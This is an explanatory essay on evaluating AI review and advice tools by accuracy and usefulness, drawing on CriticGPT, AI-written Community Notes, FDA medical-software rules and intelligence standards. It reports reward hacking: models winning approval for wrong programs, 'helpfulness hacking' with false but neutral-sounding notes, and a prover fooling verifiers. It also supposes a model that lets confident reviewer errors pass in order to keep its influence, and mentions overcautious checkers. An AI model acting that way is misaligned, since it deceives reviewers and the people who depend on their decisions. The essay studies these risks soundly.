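OpenAI's CriticGPT was a model of that kind, built to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers trained it on human ratings while making those ratings harder to game. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of each one. To make sure the bugs were hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

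The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own explanation. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also gave an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict.

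A contractor who already knows about a bug can see immediately whether a critique found it, however well the critique is written. Contractors also agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But even with planted bugs, a critic could still gain by making plausible false claims about the rest of the code.

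CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63 percent of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The 63 percent figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because the planted bugs were unusually hard for people to find.

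Critiques with more comments found more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.7 against 1.4. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 2.4 against 2.1. A developer can therefore change the balance between score and number of comments without retraining the model. The researchers did not know which balance was best. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a new model at each setting, which was too expensive.

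Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, probably because the contractors often deleted its comments. The edited reviews still had more invented bugs and nitpicks than reviews written without help.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without a critique, a second person did so for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged. Persuasive but false critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

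### A checker for training and a tool for people

CriticGPT was designed to help people produce better training data. Trębacz and colleagues drew on it for their 2025 code reviewer but considered it unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks, whereas the newer tool can read the whole program and run code. When they gave GPT-5 these abilities, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

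They also argue that a checker used during training should differ from a review tool for people. The training checker grades code written by another model, so it should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. It may also have more information about what the code should do. A review tool often has to infer this from an incomplete description, and every false alarm takes up a person's time and somewhat reduces their trust in the tool.

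By the net-benefit formula, the same comment can be worth making in training but not to a person. Suppose a comment has a 30 percent chance of being right and would save 20 minutes. If, as in the earlier examples, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, the net benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −6 minutes. During training nobody reads the comment, so checking takes almost no time. If a false alarm also does only as much damage as one lost minute, the net benefit is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 5.3 minutes.

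False alarms do little harm in training only if they are fairly random. If a checker always flags the same sound technique, the model will learn to avoid that technique. McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent new biases could make training worse. Trębacz and colleagues say that a model trained too hard to pass its checker might become overly cautious. They make a plausible case for two designs, but report no experiment comparing them with a single shared checker.

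### AI-written notes on X

The social network X provides a recent example of training on usefulness ratings. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. The raters are the reviewers in this example, because their ratings determine whether a note appears.

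Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the calculation. An algorithm looks for numbers that best predict all the ratings using this formula:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for agreement between people with similar views. The note's score is the helpfulness term, which captures the approval that viewpoint and generosity do not explain.

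Suppose 90 of 100 raters are on the left and ten are on the right. Everyone on the left gives a note 1, and everyone on the right gives it 0. Its average rating is 0.9, but most of that comes from the makeup of the group. With the two viewpoints coded as +1 and −1, the best fit is a baseline of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. Another note that gets 0.8 from both sides has a lower average but a higher baseline, 0.8, so it has the better score. (The real algorithm also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.)

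In September 2025, X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest, the Community Writer, which the Community Notes team runs. One of its models is a version of X's Grok trained further on what people had previously found helpful. Other components use past ratings to choose posts and reject drafts that are unlikely to succeed. Another deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

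X also bases an AI writer's daily note limit on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. By comparison, among human writers' notes that have enough ratings or a final status, 10.4 percent are rated helpful and 9.0 percent not helpful. AI writers therefore have a strong incentive to please the raters.

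By this standard the Community Writer has done well. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown to everyone, while using only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. When it and someone else both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60 percent of the time. This speed matters because, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement.

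Li and colleagues, who include members of the X team, had warned in 2025 that a model trained to maximize helpfulness scores might learn to write neutral-sounding, well-sourced notes that are false. They call this "helpfulness hacking". They also feared that notes would all become equally bland and inoffensive.

The scoring rule makes it hard to succeed by flattering one political side, but it protects much less against a false statistic that both sides find plausible. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can see its weaknesses. Similar designs had mixed results in the experiments on fact-checking and illegal posts.

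A persuasive mistake could also spread widely, because a few AI writers produce so many of the notes. According to the news site Indicator, eight of them wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program.

### How accurate the published notes are

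Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others, which found that 97 percent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. This is good evidence that the rating system can select accurate notes. But people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers, so the study does not show what happens when a model trains on the ratings.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less favorable. It used an AI system to check health notes and found that 14.0 percent of those rated helpful failed its correctness test. Another 11.7 percent failed its relevance test, sometimes because the cited source had little to do with the claim. The AI system can make mistakes too, so the true error rate may be lower. The notes must be mostly human-written, because the study appeared only a month after the first AI writer joined.

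In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer on the live platform from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The writer used standard models with instructions and was not specially trained on ratings. Raters near the political center scored its notes about 10 points higher than the human notes on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political views.

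Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings, and the AI notes did better on sources and neutral language. Among ratings of "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", raters marked the AI notes as incorrect 24.0 percent of the time and the human notes 22.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI notes received such ratings less often, so raters may still have found fewer errors in them overall. But the similar percentages suggest that better sources and tone explain more of the AI's advantage than fewer perceived errors do. Raters also marked the AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6 percent of the time against 25.7 percent), often because the AI had tried to correct a joke or an opinion.

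X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, which is the opposite ranking. The AI writer could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. However, R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), which covered all AI writers over seven months, found that their notes reached helpful status more than twice as often as human ones. The two studies covered different AI writers and different posts.

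*Fact-check?* (2026) compared the notes with Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts. X displayed a note on 7.0 percent of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 percent of those it judged accurate. Some notes in the second group may be right, since 37.4 percent of them added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim. The agreement between notes and verdicts may be partly circular if Grok wrote some of the notes.

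The requirement for broad agreement also leaves many false posts without a note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims it studied about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Such a strict rule may keep out some bad notes, but probably keeps out some accurate ones too.

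None of this shows whether training on helpfulness has made notes less accurate. To test that, fact-checkers would have to compare displayed notes from the specially trained Grok with other displayed notes, without knowing who wrote which. Miller and colleagues evaluated ratings, speed and volume, but not factual accuracy.

### Scoring decisions instead of ratings

A developer can make the reward harder to game by scoring the reviewer's decision against a known answer. The model then gains reward when its recommendation leads the reviewer to the right decision and loses reward when it persuades the reviewer of something false. The choice of measure made a large difference in Wen and colleagues' programming data, where training made the model about 14 points better when judged by evaluators' approval but about 14 points worse when judged by whether they reached the right decision. Both figures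 come from the same people looking at the same programs.

This measure takes a lot of human time. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 questions for reinforcement learning on question answering. If a person spent three minutes judging one answer to each, the work would take about 426 hours, and training normally needs many answers to each question. A developer can replace the human judges with a model, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their small verifier, but the prover may then learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. In their experiments, the sneaky prover could still fool some verifiers.

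The measure also needs an answer key, and models will be trained on any mistakes in it. For code, planting bugs provides known answers, but planted bugs may differ from naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues tested whether models could tell altered code from the original. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better, so a large critic might learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of finding bugs.

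Using known answers only for testing costs much less than training on them. A developer can train on ratings and periodically use known answers to check whether reviewers' decisions have also improved. Wen and colleagues' study took 150 hours of human work, which would be a small expense for a company that deploys a review tool widely.

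## Ways of judging by both standards, and the arguments for each

Someone who has measured both the accuracy and the usefulness of a review tool still has to decide how to use the two results. An invented comparison shows how much that decision matters.

A software team tries two code-review tools on the same changes. Tool A makes 100 findings, 95 of them correct, including 2 serious ones. Tool B makes 20 findings, 14 of them correct, including 6 serious ones. As in the earlier examples, each finding takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm takes another 10 minutes. A serious catch saves 600 minutes, and any other correct finding saves 2.

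| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 70% |
| Minutes saved by serious findings | 2 × 600 = 1,200 | 6 × 600 = 3,600 |
| Minutes saved by other correct findings | 93 × 2 = 186 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Minutes spent checking | 100 × 5 = 500 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Extra minutes lost to false alarms | 5 × 10 = 50 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Net value in minutes | 836 | 3,456 |

The team could choose between the tools by any of four rules.

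| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Take the tool with the highest precision | A |
| Decision benefit alone | Take the tool with the highest net value | B |
| Accuracy floor, then usefulness | Discard any tool below 80 percent precision, then take the most useful one left | A |
| Two separate scores | Report precision and net value side by side | Left to the team |

The net value measures decision benefit only if the team would have missed all of these problems without a tool. If the team would have caught five of B's six serious problems anyway, and neither of A's, B's net value would fall to 456 minutes and A would be the better choice. B's lead is much less sensitive to the other figures. The extra time spent on a false alarm would have to rise from 10 minutes to more than 2,630 before A did better.

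### Floors and severity weights

The 80 percent floor excludes the better tool and prevents very little harm. B raises six false alarms and A raises five, so B wastes only 15 more minutes of the team's time on them. A has the higher precision mainly because its 93 minor findings make its errors a smaller share of the total. B could reach the floor by adding ten true remarks about spelling, which would make 24 of its 30 findings correct, but the team would then lose another 30 minutes reading remarks of little value.

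An accuracy floor makes more sense when reviewers cannot reliably tell wrong findings from right ones, because the net-value formula assumes that they can. It is also a reasonable precaution when nobody has a good estimate of how much is saved by catching a serious problem. Even then, it is usually better to limit the harm directly than to limit the error rate. For example, if the team rejected any tool whose false alarms wasted more than two hours of reviewers' time, both tools would pass, because A's waste 75 minutes and B's waste 90.

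Another remedy is to give serious findings more weight when calculating precision, as in the table, where each minor finding and each false alarm counts once.

| Weight of a serious finding | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 95.6% | 90.3% |
| 300 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

DoorDash's weights make a critical problem count eight times as much as a low-severity one. With that ratio, B passes the floor but still ranks below A. B overtakes A only when the weight exceeds about 29. A weight of 300 matches the minutes saved, but it gives the two almost identical scores even though B is worth about four times as much. Precision, however it is weighted, does not count the problems a tool misses. Weighted recall would lower A's score for missing at least four serious problems that B found.

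The evaluator also has to decide how to weight false alarms. If B had called all six of its false alarms serious, and each also counted eight times, its weighted precision would be 54 percent instead of 90. That penalty would be fair if reviewers stop all other work to investigate a serious warning, but too harsh if they can dismiss it in a few minutes.

Reporting two scores leaves these choices to the people who will use the tool. This suits cases where users differ, since no single score ranks two tools correctly for everyone. It works best if the evaluator also publishes the counts behind the scores, so that a team can weight each kind of error by how much it matters to them. But a developer who trains a model needs one number to maximize, and a busy buyer may look only at the more familiar score.

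### The case for including usefulness

The argument for judging recommendations by more than accuracy has three premises: advice exists to improve decisions, reviewers have limited attention, and a recommendation can be accurate without being worth mentioning.

A hospital would have little reason to buy software that marks scans if the marks never affected what a doctor did. Advice can also benefit people other than the reviewer it is meant for. A peer review can teach authors something even if the committee ignores it, and a comment on code leaves a record for whoever investigates a later failure. These benefits are a reason to measure usefulness more broadly. A stronger objection to judging advice by whether it improves decisions is that "improve" depends on whose aims count. The advice that led a doctor to stop testing helped the doctor but harmed some patients. Anyone who scores decisions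 therefore has to say whose losses the score includes. Measuring accuracy doesn't require an answer to that question, but a hospital still needs one when it chooses software.

The clearest example of scarce attention is curl, whose maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month even though more than half of the year's reports had described real problems. The best reply is that a second model could read the reports for them, merge duplicates and move the important findings to the top. Running a second model is cheap, so this could help a great deal. But the model would need a standard for ranking the findings, and accuracy can't be used to rank them if they are all accurate.

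The reply to the last premise is that "This is a serious vulnerability" is also a claim, which an evaluator can score as true or false. When curl's maintainers did so, OSS Scanner's accuracy fell from 91 percent to 11 percent. An evaluator could also score the implied claim that a comment is worth five minutes of the reader's time, and accuracy would then cover everything that usefulness covers. However, the truth of that claim depends on what the reader already knows and how busy they are, so accuracy would no longer be independent of the reader, and the evaluator would in effect be measuring usefulness.

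Accuracy is still worth measuring. It is cheaper to measure than decision benefit, and a developer can measure it before anyone uses the tool. It also helps show whether a trial had disappointing results because the tool gave bad advice or because people ignored good advice, and these problems need different fixes.

### The case against

Critics of usefulness as a standard can say that it varies with the reviewer, that developers can game it, and that it may reward telling people what they expect.

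Usefulness varies with the user. A warning that helps a novice may not help an expert, and a person can stop benefiting from a tool, as DeepMind's fact-checkers stopped benefiting from quotations after practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* calls the goal a "moving target". The best reply to this objection is that medicines also work differently in different patients, so researchers test them on the kind of people who will take them. Similarly, for software that marks scans, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends testing with clinicians who are representative of those who will use the product. Accuracy also varies more than it seems to, because the same detector has lower precision where the disease is rarer. The stronger objection is therefore that usefulness is harder to retest after every update, since developers can't reassemble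 thirty radiologists as easily as they can rerun an accuracy test overnight.

Gaming is a serious problem for ratings, since models have learned to win approval for wrong programs. But a developer can also game accuracy, for example by adding ten correct remarks about spelling. Where the right answers are known, scoring reviewers' decisions against them is harder to game than either ratings or accuracy.

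The hardest worry to answer is that a model will tell reviewers what they expect to hear. Reviewers may give high ratings to advice that agrees with them, and they can accept it without effort. Judging the model by decision benefit seems to avoid this problem, because merely repeating the reviewer's judgment leaves the decision unchanged and scores nothing. But a model can lose trust, and therefore influence, by contradicting reviewers who feel sure. A model trained for decision benefit might therefore learn to let some of their confident mistakes pass so that they would listen to it on other decisions.

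That might even produce the best decisions overall, but it would be disturbing to discover in a medical tool. A separate accuracy score for cases where the reviewer was confident and wrong would reveal it, but a single score for the team's results would not. This is probably the strongest reason to report accuracy and usefulness separately, even when the goal is better decisions.

### If the model is better than the reviewer

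Another objection is that once a model outperforms its reviewers, replacing them may matter more than making its advice useful to them. DeepMind's fact-checking model was already more accurate overall than the human reviewers, and in Amin and colleagues' theory, a strong enough AI does best alone if people never get better at using it.

The objection exposes a weakness in decision benefit, which compares the assisted reviewer only with the same reviewer working alone. Guo and colleagues use a stricter baseline, the better of the reviewer alone and the model alone. They compare this baseline with a benchmark, the score of an ideal decision maker who sees both answers and chooses between them case by case. Suppose a reviewer alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the model alone gets 85, and the ideal decision maker would get 90. If the reviewer gets 80 with the model's help, the decision benefit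 is 10 cases, but the result is 5 below the baseline of 85. Even perfect choices between the two answers would beat the model alone by only 5 cases. A trial that leaves out the model's score can make a tool look successful when the assisted reviewer does worse than the model alone.

People who want to keep the reviewer usually appeal to accountability, value judgments or independent checking.

The argument from accountability is that someone must answer for a decision. A defendant who has to pay bail, or a patient whose cancer went untreated, should be able to demand reasons from a person who had the power to decide otherwise. This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but a weaker one for having that person decide every case, because a hospital can be liable for software that acts alone, as it is for faulty equipment. If reviewers have no time to check what they sign, they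 take the blame for decisions they do not really control. Accountability therefore supports keeping a reviewer only if the recommendation gives that reviewer a real chance to disagree.

The need for value judgments is a more promising reason to have humans make the decisions. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the comparison between judge and formula depended on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is relative to a missed crime. Accurate crime predictions can't settle that question. But a legislature or a court could settle it once and have a model apply the answer to every case, perhaps more consistently than a series of judges would. So this argument mainly supports human control over the aims. It also supports human decisions in individual cases where the aims are hard to state in advance or belong to the person affected, such as a patient deciding how much pain to accept for a longer life.

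Independent checking helps when the reviewer and the model make different mistakes, as DeepMind's people and model did on the sentences where the model was least confident. But it becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a model's errors but also wrongly overturns 1 percent of its correct answers. If the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 and introduces 9. If a better model makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer corrects 5 and introduces about 10, so checking every case adds more errors than it removes.

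Checking can also be impossible at the moment of decision. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA received a petition from the company Harrison.ai in October 2025 to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. One argument for the exemption was that radiologists would readily detect any change in the software that affected safety. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, pointing out that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy.

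These weaknesses suggest that people could eventually check samples of a model's decisions instead of every one. Fewer people would then read the model's output, but it would still have to be useful to them, because an auditor who spends an hour on twenty cases needs to find mistakes easily. Even if the model replaced the reviewer, plain accuracy would not be enough, since someone would still have to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order an unnecessary biopsy.

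### What US law requires of medical software

One American law depends directly on whether the reviewer can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
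- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The last condition doesn't require the software to reach a minimum accuracy or to improve decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on how the agency interprets the law, recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's method, its data and the results of any validation studies, but it sets no minimum for those results. In effect, the law leaves clinicians to catch errors that a regulator might otherwise have looked for before the software was sold.

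Under the guidance, software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because checking takes time. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has still not said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance also warns against overloading clinicians and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, advice that concerns usefulness more than accuracy.

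The condition's main weakness is that it concerns what the developer intends, and clinicians may not do the checking. The guidance says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. The experiments give little reason to assume an explanation is enough, since DeepMind's participants did worse when they could read the reasoning of a model that was wrong.

Software that reads medical images cannot use this exemption, and its rules come much closer to judging by both standards. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) contains a binding rule for software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay. Manufacturers must describe how well the software performs alone and show that it improves clinicians' performance in reading the images. The rule for diagnostic software in the eCFR, the online edition of federal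 regulations, also requires better reader performance and leaves decisions to the clinical user.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* explains how a manufacturer can show such an improvement. Typically, a group of clinicians reads the same set of images with and without the software. If they do so in separate sessions, the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that they don't remember the cases. If the software is meant for use after an ordinary reading, both readings can take place in one session, with the software's marks shown as soon as the clinician finishes the first. The guidance notes that results may depend on when the marks appear, how many there are and what shape they have, none of which would affect a score for the software alone.

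For some other detection software, such as programs that look for growths in scans of the colon, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) always recommends a test of the software alone but sometimes lets the manufacturer skip the test with clinicians. The manufacturer is most likely to be allowed to skip it for a new version of an existing product. The new version must do better than the old one on the same images, either by finding more abnormalities without more false alarms or by raising fewer false alarms without missing more abnormalities. Its marks must also fall in reasonably similar places to the old version's.

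The requirement about places exists because two programs with similar scores may mark different things and so affect clinicians differently. One program might find 80 of 100 growths by marking the large ones that doctors would see anyway, while another might find 80 that include most of the small ones. Both have the same recall, but the second has a higher marginal value. The FDA's guidance therefore accounts for the gap that Amin and colleagues describe in theory.

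These rules still leave out much of what matters to a hospital. A test with clinicians usually takes place outside normal work, often with an unusually high share of diseased patients, and it measures how well the clinicians read images, not what happens to the patients. The guidance covers reading time only when the manufacturer makes specific claims about it, so a test could miss labor savings like those found in the Swedish screening trial.

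The rules also barely address whether a benefit lasts. During the 2020 rulemaking, one commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use after sale when necessary. The FDA declined, partly because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years. The lack of reports is weak evidence of continuing benefit, because a tool that has merely stopped helping is unlikely to cause an incident that anyone would report.

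### Accuracy and relevance in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies apply both standards to reports by human analysts, who also advise people with the power to decide. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine standards of "tradecraft", or analytic method. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The fifth standard is relevance to the customer, meaning the official who receives the report, and the eighth is accuracy. ODNI's directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the same standards in relation to analytic bias.

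Under the accuracy standard, analysts must make the most accurate judgments they can, but they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A simple precision score lacks this safeguard. An analyst who predicted only what everyone already expected might have a perfect record and be of no use, as might a review tool that commented only on spelling.

Under ICD 203, analysts should address issues that matter to the customer, but they must not shape their assessments to promote a particular audience, agenda or policy. This also answers the worry about telling people what they expect, because the customer's needs can influence which questions an analyst takes up but not the conclusions. A developer could apply the same distinction to a review tool by letting the reviewer choose which kinds of problems it looks for, while scoring its claims about those problems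 against the facts.

ICD 203 sets no numerical minimum and does not say how much accuracy an agency should give up for relevance. It tells agencies to use the standards as the main criteria for evaluating their reports, which makes it closest to the rule of keeping separate scores. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, complains that relevance is listed fifth and that readers may conclude it is not a priority. The order is weak evidence that relevance is a low priority, because the directive applies all nine standards to every report and separately requires analysis to arrive in time for officials to act on it. The piece's claim that relevance and speed will conflict with rigor and completeness is more convincing. The directive leaves analysts and their managers to settle that conflict in each report.
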